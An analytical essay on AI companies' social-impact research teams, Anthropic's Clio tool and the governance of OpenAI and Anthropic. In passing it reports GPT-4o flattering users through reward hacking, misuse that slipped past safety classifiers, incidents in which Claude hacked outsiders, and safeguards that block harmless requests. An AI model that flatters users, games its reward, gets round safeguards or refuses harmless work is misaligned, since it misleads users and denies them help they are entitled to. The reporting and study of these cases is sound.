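A month later OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered people and agreed with almost anything. This was a real case of reward hacking. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

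In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI after he killed himself following long conversations with ChatGPT. In October the company published estimates of how many users showed signs of distress in a given week. It estimated that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap. OpenAI cautioned that its figures could change because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

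The company had also trained ChatGPT, with help from more than 170 clinicians, to recognise distress, avoid endorsing delusions and encourage people to talk to someone they know. OpenAI estimated that this cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent. It wrote the standards and graded the responses itself, so the figure is more useful for comparing its own models than for judging whether any of them is safe. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard tests before releasing a model, which was a more durable change. A researcher worried about dependence could now point to a test score, though OpenAI still decided which scores were acceptable.

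Commercial pressure continued throughout. That November, The New York Times reported that the head of ChatGPT had told employees the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that the company wanted 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. If some people come back every day because they are dependent on the product, a team trying to reduce dependence will sometimes conflict with a team trying to raise daily use, even though safer replies don't necessarily drive users away.

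Andrea Vallone led the team that worked out how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. Wired reported in November 2025 that she would leave at the end of the year, and in January she joined Anthropic to work under Jan Leike, the former head of Superalignment. OpenAI said it was looking for a replacement and had her team report to Johannes Heidecke in the meantime, but he left the following summer. Vallone did not publicly accuse OpenAI of blocking her work, and her research had already changed the product, so we can conclude only that she left. A stronger criticism of OpenAI is that it made much of that change after people had been hurt.

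### Advertising and candour

Zoë Hitzig, an economist and poet, spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models and on early safety policies. She and Cunningham wrote *How People Use ChatGPT* with Chatterji and others in 2025, according to the list of papers on Cunningham's website. She resigned in February 2026, when OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained her reasons in The New York Times.

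Hitzig accepted that AI is expensive to run and did not object to advertising as such. City AM's *Should we be worried that AI’s referees are leaving the pitch?* quotes her as calling people's conversations with ChatGPT an "archive of human candour". They had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and doubts about God, partly because they believed it had no hidden agenda. Her concern was that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate users in ways nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent.

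She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules, but feared that the company would come to depend on the income and then relax the rules, as she thought Facebook had done after promising users control over their data. She suggested either finding other ways to pay for free access, such as a surcharge on businesses that use AI to replace workers, or setting up independent oversight with real power over how the company uses conversations.

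OpenAI had set out its limits in January. The test would cover adults in the United States on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. The company promised:

- to label advertisements and keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, which they would not influence;
- to keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell users' data to them;
- to show no advertisements near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics;
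- to let users turn off personalisation;
- not to optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend on it.

These limits address some of Hitzig's objections better than others. Someone who asks about insomnia should not see an advertisement for sleeping pills beside the answer, and no drug company should receive the question. The rules keep advertisers from reading conversations, but OpenAI's own software can still use the subject of a conversation to choose an advertisement, and past chats too if the user allows it.

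In the sample used for Hitzig's paper with Cunningham, 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. People were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week by the summer of 2025, so that share would amount to about 340 million messages a week.

Advertising also makes it more expensive for OpenAI to act if wellbeing researchers find that heavy users would be better off talking to ChatGPT less. Heavy free users mostly cost OpenAI money when there are no advertisements, even if some later subscribe, but advertising makes each extra conversation another chance to show one. OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent addresses this problem, but outsiders would need its internal targets and experiments to check whether the company keeps it.

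Hitzig wrote that OpenAI seemed to have "stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer". She was describing a change of priorities, and the start of advertising supports that description. She did not report being prevented from publishing a study, and her claim that the rules would weaken was a prediction.

### The "head of ethics"

In August 2026, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* called Chloé Bakalar the latest in a string of safety leaders to leave. The original report, the Financial Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, also used "head of ethics" in its headline but gave her actual job title as "AI ethics lead". She does not seem to have led a department. A person familiar with her role told the newspaper that she was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and had no replacement.

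Bakalar had joined in August 2025 after six years at Meta, where she was chief ethicist. At OpenAI she worked mainly on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and the debate over whether machines could be conscious. This work overlaps with the research on emotional reliance but differs from testing models for dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) nevertheless listed her exit among departures from the safety and alignment teams.

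She left in July without a public announcement and declined to comment, so the public doesn't know why she left or whether she disagreed with the company.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams build it into their models. Bakalar had made a similar point at a conference, warning that no developer should have a single person as its "moral centre", but at the time OpenAI was employing her to lead the work.

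## Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, 2021 to 2026

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team grew while Twitter, Microsoft and Meta closed similar teams. It began in 2021 with one person, Deep Ganguli, then research director at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. His friend Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, hired him to make sure AI "interacts positively with people".

*It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025), an article in The Verge, describes how the team grew. Ganguli worked alone while Anthropic was only a research lab. Esin Durmus joined in February 2023, a month before the company launched its chatbot, Claude, and Alex Tamkin joined soon after, making it a team of three. By December 2025, the team had nine members in a company of more than 2,000 people.

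The team's latest published headcount appears to be nine. That is less than half a percent of Anthropic's staff and slightly fewer people than Google's Ethical AI team had in 2020. Most members told Field that they had more ideas than time, and Ganguli hoped to hire more people soon.

Ganguli described his job as finding "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons not to publicise, and telling Anthropic's leaders and the public about them. At first his team could only test models before release and guess how people would use them. Once Claude had millions of users, their conversations contained evidence of how they used it, but were often too private for researchers to read.

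### How Clio groups conversations

The team's answer was Clio, a tool that uses Claude to summarise what people do with Claude. (Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026.) Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described how it works. Suppose a woman tells Claude that her husband, the only dentist in a small town, has emptied their joint account, and asks how to find a divorce lawyer. Clio would handle her conversation, along with many thousands of others, in seven steps:

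1. Claude reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants done, while leaving out private details. The answer here might be "find a divorce lawyer".
2. Another model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A standard method called k-means sorts the answers into groups. It treats each list of numbers as a point in space and starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats this until the groups settle.
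4. Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. Claude reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
6. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
7. Clio arranges the groups under broader headings, such as legal advice, so that an analyst can browse thousands of them.

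An analyst would see a title like "Help people find divorce lawyers" and the size of the group, but not the woman's message. Clio's definition of private information covers anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people, so Claude should remove the dentist in the first step. If it doesn't, three later steps can still catch the mistake.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. It identified the right topic 94 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. When they ran it on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

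The privacy steps also limit what researchers can learn. Clio discards small groups, so it would miss one person planning something terrible. It also can't show what people do after they close the chat, such as whether the woman found a lawyer or went back to her husband because Claude gave her bad advice.

### What the classifiers missed

Anthropic already had classifiers, programs that flag conversations that may break its rules. Clio found abuse that the classifiers had missed because the pattern was visible only across many accounts. In September 2024, Clio grouped conversations from a network of automated accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines. According to *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's announcement of the tool, no single conversation broke the rules, but the coordinated activity did. Staff investigated and removed the accounts. They also removed accounts that used one elaborate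 prompt to generate sexual role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude.

Tamkin and colleagues then looked for weaknesses in the classifiers. They had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared the average rating in each group with the share of that group the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71.

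The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when a user asked Claude to translate it. They flagged 60 percent of conversations in a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31 percent in another group on unrestricted role-play with sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and conversations about the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons.

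These figures depend on treating one Claude model's ratings as correct, so they are better for showing where to look than for measuring how much the classifiers missed. Claude may also have refused to help in some of the conversations that the classifiers missed.

Field reported that after the study, Anthropic did more to detect coordinated misuse and made Clio a regular part of its safety monitoring. It is unclear how much the classifiers improved. Miles McCain, who built Clio, said he was "pretty surprised" that the company let the team be so open about its failings.

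For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off some of Clio's privacy protections. It skips the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace the results back to individual accounts. Staff would struggle to ban a spammer without this access, but it means that a tool for studying society also helps the company police its users. This probably helped the team too, because trust and safety staff now rely on a system that the social-impact researchers built, which gives the company a practical reason to keep those researchers.

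### Rules from the public

The team also worked on how Claude should behave. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles. In March 2023 Saffron Huang, who had started a non-profit to give the public more say over technology, proposed a joint project. About 1,000 randomly chosen Americans discussed and set rules for a chatbot. Anthropic compared the results with its own constitution and made some changes.

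This let the public make suggestions, but Anthropic decided which to adopt. The participants were also all American, although Durmus's first paper at the company had warned that chatbots' opinions may not fairly represent views from around the world. Huang joined the team in 2024.

### The Economic Index

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once messaged Ganguli to suggest studying AI's economic effects, without realising the team was already discussing how to do it. That work became the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude in each US state and around the world. The index matches conversations to the tasks that make up different occupations, much as OpenAI's economists did with ChatGPT.

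The Index therefore has a similar weakness. It can show that people increasingly ask Claude to draft contracts, but not whether a law firm has stopped hiring junior lawyers. McCain told Field that usage data leaves researchers "to sort of guess what the actual impact on society will be". Until September 2025, the team's published analyses also covered only consumers, not businesses that build Claude into their own software. Those businesses are probably better placed to automate a whole job than a person using a chat window.

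Anthropic's *Economics* page now lists the Index under a separate economics group, which also pays for outside research. In May 2026 the company promised to publish more detailed figures more often, along with a monthly survey of how people think AI is affecting their work. A month later it pledged $200 million for research on AI's economic impact, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026).

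### Eighty thousand interviews

Usage data can't show how people feel about AI, so the team also asked them. It had Claude conduct the interviews, and first tried this on 1,250 professionals. In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part, and in one week Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. Claude asked everyone the same main questions and wrote its own follow-ups based on their answers. Other Claude-based software then sorted the answers into categories.

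Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which Huang led, paired five benefits with the harms they might bring. The table shows how many people raised each benefit and harm, and how many spoke from experience rather than expectation.

| Benefit | Raised it | Had seen it | Related harm | Raised it | Had seen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 33% | 30% | Declining ability to think | 17% | 8% |
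| Better decisions | 22% | 19% | Unreliable answers | 37% | 29% |
| Emotional support | 16% | 13% | Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% |
| Saving time | 50% | 37% | Illusory productivity | 18% | 17% |
| Economic opportunity | 28% | 19% | Losing work | 18% | 4% |

People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Teachers were at least two and a half times as likely as the average person to say they had seen AI weaken people's thinking, presumably that of their students.

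The answers also bear on the dispute over what AI safety should cover. About 7 percent of people worried about extinction or uncontrollable AI and about 5 percent about bias and discrimination, compared with 27 percent who mentioned unreliable answers and 22 percent who mentioned jobs. But Claude had asked how AI might develop in ways that conflicted with each person's own hopes, so people who had just described wanting more time with their children may not have mentioned bioweapons or biased mortgage algorithms.

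Anthropic acknowledged that its sample consisted of active users who already found Claude useful, and that Claude asked about hopes before fears. The choice of sample is probably a serious problem. In a separate Anthropic survey, 54 percent of people who used AI at work every day worried about losing their jobs to it, compared with 70 percent of people who didn't use it at all. Someone who lost a job to AI and now avoids it probably wouldn't have a Claude account. People may also be more polite about AI when an AI is interviewing them.

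Anthropic still published some complaints from the survey, but researchers who publish a balanced study may not control which parts of it their company repeats. One American said Claude had reinforced a false picture of their family, and a graduate student compared confiding in Claude to having an affair. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, quoted happier answers, such as one from a Colombian worker who had found time to cook with their mother.

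### Who approves the work

Field reported that the team can't publish without Anthropic's approval. Google had the same power over its Ethical AI team, whose researchers also published a great deal for a while. Anthropic staff say their leaders have used this power differently. Ganguli said he had never felt unsupported by them, "not once in my whole four years". Executives rarely assign the team projects, so it mostly chooses its own questions. When Ganguli recruited Huang and another researcher, both were considering graduate school at MIT and worried that they would have less freedom to publish at a company. He told them that so far Anthropic had let him publish even findings that exposed problems it needed to fix.

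These are the views of current employees, and public relations staff stayed with the reporter throughout the visit. The Clio paper is better evidence because it lists the company's failures in detail. Nobody seems to have publicly accused Anthropic of blocking one of the team's papers, as researchers accused Google of doing. But requiring approval can shape research even if no paper is rejected, because researchers may avoid subjects they expect to cause trouble.

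The team's members complained more about having too little influence than about censorship. Influence matters because a company can get credit for openness by publishing its researchers' findings, then ignore them. Most members wanted Anthropic to use their findings to improve Claude and products such as Claude Code, its programming tool. Ganguli met the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, every month, and they often discussed how to do that.

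### The Anthropic Institute

On 11 March 2026 Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute, an internal research group led by Clark, who became the company's head of public benefit. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it combined three existing teams: Societal Impacts, Economic Research and the Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in new models. The institute started with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*.

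The merger put social-impact and catastrophic-risk researchers under one manager. This is close to what Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommended, although the alignment team stayed separate. Clark is a founder, so the group has a senior defender, but it also depends heavily on him. One of his first hires was Zoë Hitzig, who had left OpenAI a month earlier over its advertising plans. Her job is to connect the economists' work with model training.

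The Societal Impacts team probably still belongs to the institute. In its May 2026 research agenda, Anthropic (2026) assigned the team the question of how AI changes the people and institutions that use it, including whether people think less critically when they defer to AI and what happens to a society's beliefs when much of the population consults the same few models. The team's current web page does not mention the institute, though the economics team's page links to it. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a move, so the difference may mean only that the pages have different editors.

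The team's official purpose has broadened, at least in wording. When the institute opened, Anthropic said the team studied how people use AI in the real world. On the team's page, Anthropic now says the team studies how AI affects people, "individually and collectively", and uses the findings to improve the company's models and products.

The institute doesn't seem to have caused this change. In *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts* (2026), a job advertisement published five days before the launch, Anthropic sought someone to "close the loop" between observing Claude's behaviour and improving it. The new hire would join the Models Research Pod, test whether Claude gives good advice when the stakes are high, and work with the people who train it. Anthropic offered between $350,000 and $850,000 a year, which suggests that it takes the job seriously.

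The team's members had asked for this kind of influence, and their findings should now reach Claude sooner. The risk is that product work will take time away from their research. Meta also moved its Responsible AI staff closer to its products, and the team was absorbed into the group building them. Anthropic's team has kept its name and its own research programme. But a researcher who improves Claude's advice on debt will produce something the company can use much sooner than if they spend a year studying whether Claude makes people worse at managing money.

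### What outsiders can check

In August 2026 the team published data from a trial in which outsiders used Clio to study Claude's users. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) names three groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each chose its own questions and received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May. Anthropic believes no AI company had previously let outsiders run public, independent studies of its usage data.

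The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people handed Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. In Oxford's early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warmer, though cheerful people may draw warmer replies. METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

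The contracts let Anthropic review the work only for users' privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that could help people misuse Claude. Within those limits, the researchers may publish findings that embarrass the company. "Confidential information" could cover a lot, but the researchers still have a stronger promise than any Anthropic is publicly known to have made to its own team.

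Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company altered or withheld between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the groups in each study, mostly because they described ways around Claude's safeguards. The 3.3 percent for Oxford excludes all answers to one question, which Anthropic removed because it suspected that bad wording had made them misleading. The Societal Impacts team had the final say on what to share, and it had chosen partners it already knew and trusted.

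Anyone can now download the groups and counts that the three partners received, check whether Stanford's figures support its conclusions, and look for patterns that Stanford ignored. But outsiders cannot read the conversations, so they cannot check whether Claude sorted them correctly.

This matters because Claude will answer even a poor question. In Anthropic's example, if a researcher asks about every user's attitude to running, Claude might infer from a request for a book recommendation that the user dislikes running. Claude also tends to exaggerate problems, such as by calling ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore warns against using the descriptions to estimate how common a harm is. It suggests sorting conversations into fixed categories instead, but outsiders can't do that with Claude users' conversations unless Anthropic runs the study for them.

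The data also does not follow people over time, so it cannot show whether someone who talks to Claude every night becomes lonelier. It excludes conversations from business customers.

Releasing more detail would help researchers but could expose users. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the released data and failed, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue that this audit is not conclusive, because they extracted private details from artificial medical conversations in a local copy of Clio. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too difficult to be worth the effort.

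### What the findings have cost

None of the team's published findings is known to have delayed a model, ended a profitable feature or lost Anthropic a large customer. Some had smaller downsides for the company. The Clio paper showed competitors what people use Claude for, which Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged could harm Anthropic commercially. It also showed the public that people were using Claude to write pornography and that the classifiers often missed it. Anthropic may have gained from removing the resellers' accounts, since the resellers were breaking its rules and possibly undercutting its prices.

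Twitter and OpenAI have also published awkward findings about their own products. Twitter's ethics team was gone about a year after its study of the timeline. Publishing one such result is therefore a poor predictor of whether a company's researchers will keep their jobs.

Anthropic's team has also had an easier time than most. The company's value rose from $183 billion to about $350 billion in the last months of 2025, according to Field, so the team's nine salaries are a trivial expense. The team has not been through a fall in revenue like Meta's or a change of owner like Twitter's. But it has lasted through the kind of race to release new models that led to Microsoft's Ethics and Society team losing most of its staff.

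Anthropic's economists are at least discussing the conflict openly. In September 2026 the chief economist, Peter McCrory, told an audience at Harvard that he wanted the company to understand the trade-offs between public benefit and commercial gain in its decisions. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reported that his team was studying whether Anthropic could steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them. He didn't know whether that was possible, and he expected AI to widen inequality.

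The results most likely to cost Anthropic money are still to come. After the 81,000 interviews, the company planned a study of whether Claude improves people's wellbeing over time. If some users turn out to be better off using Claude less, Anthropic could add reminders to take a break without losing much revenue, since people on a monthly plan pay the same however long they talk. Evidence that business customers were using Claude to replace junior staff would be harder to act on, because those customers would be paying for Claude to do that work.

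## Whether ownership and company law can protect such work

If Anthropic's researchers found that Claude was replacing junior staff, the company's directors could legally act on the finding even if doing so reduced profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company that must balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. OpenAI has been one since October 2025. Each company has also given a separate body power over its board. Neither has yet had to answer to public shareholders, but both have been preparing to sell shares to the public.

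Anthropic filed confidentially for a share offering on 1 June 2026 and published its prospectus on 26 October. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) left the price and number of shares blank, and the company could not sell any shares until the filing took effect with the US markets regulator. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, described OpenAI's offering in June as expected. In August, the press reported that OpenAI was still preparing for it.

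### The duty to balance

Anthropic's directors have to weigh the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose in its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The 2021 charter, which Willison (2026) quotes, referred instead to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". A social-impact team could have cited the word "social" to justify its work, but neither version obliges Anthropic to employ such a team.

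The duty leaves the directors a lot of freedom. Suppose the Societal Impacts team found that people who confide in Claude every night become lonelier. The directors could order a change that halves the number of such conversations. They could also leave Claude unchanged, on the grounds that the revenue pays for alignment research, which benefits humanity too. A court would probably accept either decision if the directors had informed themselves and had no personal stake in the outcome.

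Few people could bring the case anyway. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests. In a listed company, they need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A lonely user might sue over an injury, but neither she nor the researchers could sue over the directors' failure to weigh her interests. Anthropic concedes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its legal form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone besides shareholders.

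The duty is more useful to executives as a defence against shareholders. A shareholder who complains that nine researchers repeatedly find reasons to sell less of the product has a weaker case against a public benefit corporation than against an ordinary company. The law therefore does little for a social-impact team unless executives already want to keep it.

### Who elects the directors

Anthropic thought the duty was not enough, and by 2023 it had added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has five seats for people with no financial interest in the company, and the trustees choose their own successors. The table shows how the trust would share power with the other owners after the offering.

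| Class of share | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | The election and removal of four of the seven directors |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on other matters, including the other three directors |
| A | The public, and the founders as individuals | The remaining 49.9% of those votes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
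| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |

The founders' majority is hard to reduce. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing new shares would not dilute it, and that a founder could give away 98 percent of their own shares and keep their say. If most of the founders can't agree on a vote, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders. Class F lapses once there have been fewer than three founders left for 90 days. After that, the directors would serve staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers, according to the Reuters report *Who controls powerful AI?*, published by KSL.

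This structure protects staff from a change of owner like the one at Twitter, whose ethics team was gone about a week later. Nobody could take control of Anthropic against the founders' wishes while their special share lasts. But founders can close teams too. Mark Zuckerberg also controls Meta through shares with extra votes, and Meta broke up two teams that worked on the effects of its products.

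Anthropic's founders may be friendlier to such work. Jack Clark, who hired the first member of the Societal Impacts team and now runs the institute the team joined, has one of the seven votes on how to use the Class F share. Jared Kaplan, who met the team's head every month, has another. Their support is valuable, but the team would lose it if they left.

Investors without votes can also press a company. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company with commitments that large has a strong reason not to slow its own sales, whoever elects its directors.

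### What the trustees can do

The trustees can replace most of the board, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing gives them no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. They choose directors, the directors oversee executives, and the executives set budgets and approve publications, so the trustees' power doesn't entitle any researcher to a salary or to publish a paper. If Anthropic cut the Societal Impacts team from nine people to four, the trustees might not find out until the cut was public.

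The trust has also been slow to use its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the charter in force on 7 October, found that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors the trust had chosen and three it hadn't, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. So for about five months, the trust lacked the majority Anthropic had designed it to have.

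The trust's chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and the other two trustees are a national security expert and a physicist. One seat was empty in late October. Mowshowitz complained that the trust looked like a body for good governance and not for AI safety, meaning safety in the narrow sense. Social-impact researchers might prefer these trustees, since a global health executive and an economist who studied financial crises are likely to be interested in AI's effects on jobs and poor countries. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said the company had a responsibility to understand AI's economic effects and to act on them.

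### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's survival was uncertain for years because Anthropic kept its agreement private. Its designers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. They called this a "failsafe" and said the required majority would grow over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that, without the details, outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

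Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School, who wrote a paper on these structures with Idan Reiter, thinks such an escape route is good. They found only three businesses that had ever let guardians of a mission override investors. At Ben & Jerry's, independent directors refused in 2021 to renew the licence of the firm that sold its ice cream in Israel. The parent company, Unilever, lost billions in market value, then overruled the directors and gave the Israeli firm permanent rights. At OpenAI, the directors who had worried most about safety lost their seats after failing to remove Sam Altman in 2023. Both groups of directors ended up further from their goals. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's trustees would behave more carefully because investors could remove them.

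His argument is persuasive about dramatic gestures but less reassuring for a research team, because a trust that backs down rather than annoy investors is also unlikely to fight for a study they dislike.

Some of this power now seems to have shifted from investors to insiders. In Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The employees' role could help researchers, because the founders couldn't get rid of the trust unless the researchers' colleagues agreed. It could also hurt researchers, because many employees own stock and would lose money if the trustees delayed a profitable model.

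Anthropic published the trust agreement with its IPO filing, so outsiders can now see who may enforce it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that outside shareholders can sue only if they hold 10 percent of the voting power, not counting the founders' special share and any shares that trustees own. They must have held that stake for a year and must keep it until the lawsuit ends. At Anthropic's expected value of $1.5 trillion, such a stake would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders can enforce the agreement without meeting that threshold, but they are the parties an outsider would most likely want to sue.

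### OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. It appoints every OpenAI director, while the trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also veto safety-related decisions. Fried contrasts this arrangement with Anthropic's earlier terms because OpenAI's investors cannot vote to remove the foundation.

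However, nearly every director of the foundation is also a director of the company it is supposed to supervise, and Fried says Altman chose the current board. A director who approved a budget for the company is unlikely to object to it when acting for the foundation.

During its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Fried thinks this hardly matters, because state attorneys general still require the foundation to attend to safety and security. He worries more that OpenAI will ask them to loosen that requirement if its structure discourages people from buying its shares.

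Non-profit control did not stop OpenAI from breaking up its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams under the old structure. The company broke up Mission Alignment about four months after the new structure began. The committee may be able to veto a dangerous release, but a company can close a team without releasing anything. Whether an executive's decision to move seven people to other jobs would count as "safety-related" depends on how broadly the committee reads its powers.

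### Two decisions in February 2026

Anthropic made two decisions in February 2026 that point in opposite directions. In one, it refused the Pentagon's request to use its models for any lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

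The courts have disagreed about the label. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label. By 26 October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however it ended, and that some customers might delay buying from it or not buy at all.

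Mass surveillance is a social harm that many people in the narrow tradition would place outside AI safety. Anthropic accepted the loss of federal business partly to avoid contributing to it, which is better evidence than any mission statement that the company will sometimes give up business to prevent such harm. But the decision was up to its leaders, who could have given way without breaching the duty to balance, since directors could have argued that helping to defend a democracy benefits humanity.

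That same month, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing dangerous models. It removed its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Sharma explains that under the new version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risk assessment and the resulting plan are good enough. If Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because rivals' systems would pose much of the danger anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report.

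The trust has a real say on catastrophic risk at that point. Before each release, the company's Frontier Red Team also looks for abilities that would help hackers, and a board committee on safety and risk helps with oversight. The process Sharma describes has no similar requirement to ask the Societal Impacts team whether a new model makes people dependent on it. He wants boards to work out beforehand what a 90-day delay would cost, so they know whether they can afford to use their safeguards. A company could make the same calculation for a feature its social-impact researchers wanted to change.

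### The critics and Amodei's reply

In October, Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI policy, made nine complaints about Anthropic, including one about the policy change. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists all nine and reprints Amodei's answer. Some concerned the company's pace, such as its $500 billion in deals for computing power and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Calvin also objected to a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which he said contained no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally.

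Other complaints concerned Anthropic's lobbying. The company had shared a draft bill with Congress that would have replaced significant parts of state AI law. It had also sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, saying that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration.

Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill and the letter better, but defended the change to the scaling policy as necessary flexibility. He argued more broadly that Anthropic starts a "race to the top" by showing other companies that they can build AI responsibly, and that this works far better when Anthropic is among the leaders. On this view, a company that stopped alone would lose its influence over those that carried on. Mowshowitz found a similar position in the share filing, where Anthropic treats slowing frontier AI development as something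 for the whole industry to do together.

The argument has some merit, since one company's pause would not stop its rivals. But the pressure to keep going is greatest when the race is fastest, which is also when a promise to stop would be most useful. Anthropic dropped the promise even though the public benefit duty and the trust were both in place. A research team that relied on a written company policy for its budget would be no better protected.

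Amodei answered with his own list of choices that had cost Anthropic money. He said the company had supported a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, delayed a model called Mythos, refused to sell to companies based in China, and accepted biological safeguards so strict that they block some harmless requests. The filing adds that Anthropic chose not to build image and video generators so it could use the computing power for its research and safety priorities, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story in Ya Libnan.

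Amodei acknowledged that a sceptic could find an ulterior motive for each item. Mowshowitz believed the costs were substantial, though he thought other considerations had left the company little choice in several cases. Even on the most charitable reading, nearly everything on the list is a decision by executives about products or politics, so the list doesn't show what they would do with an awkward finding from their own social scientists.

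### Where social impact fits in the annual report

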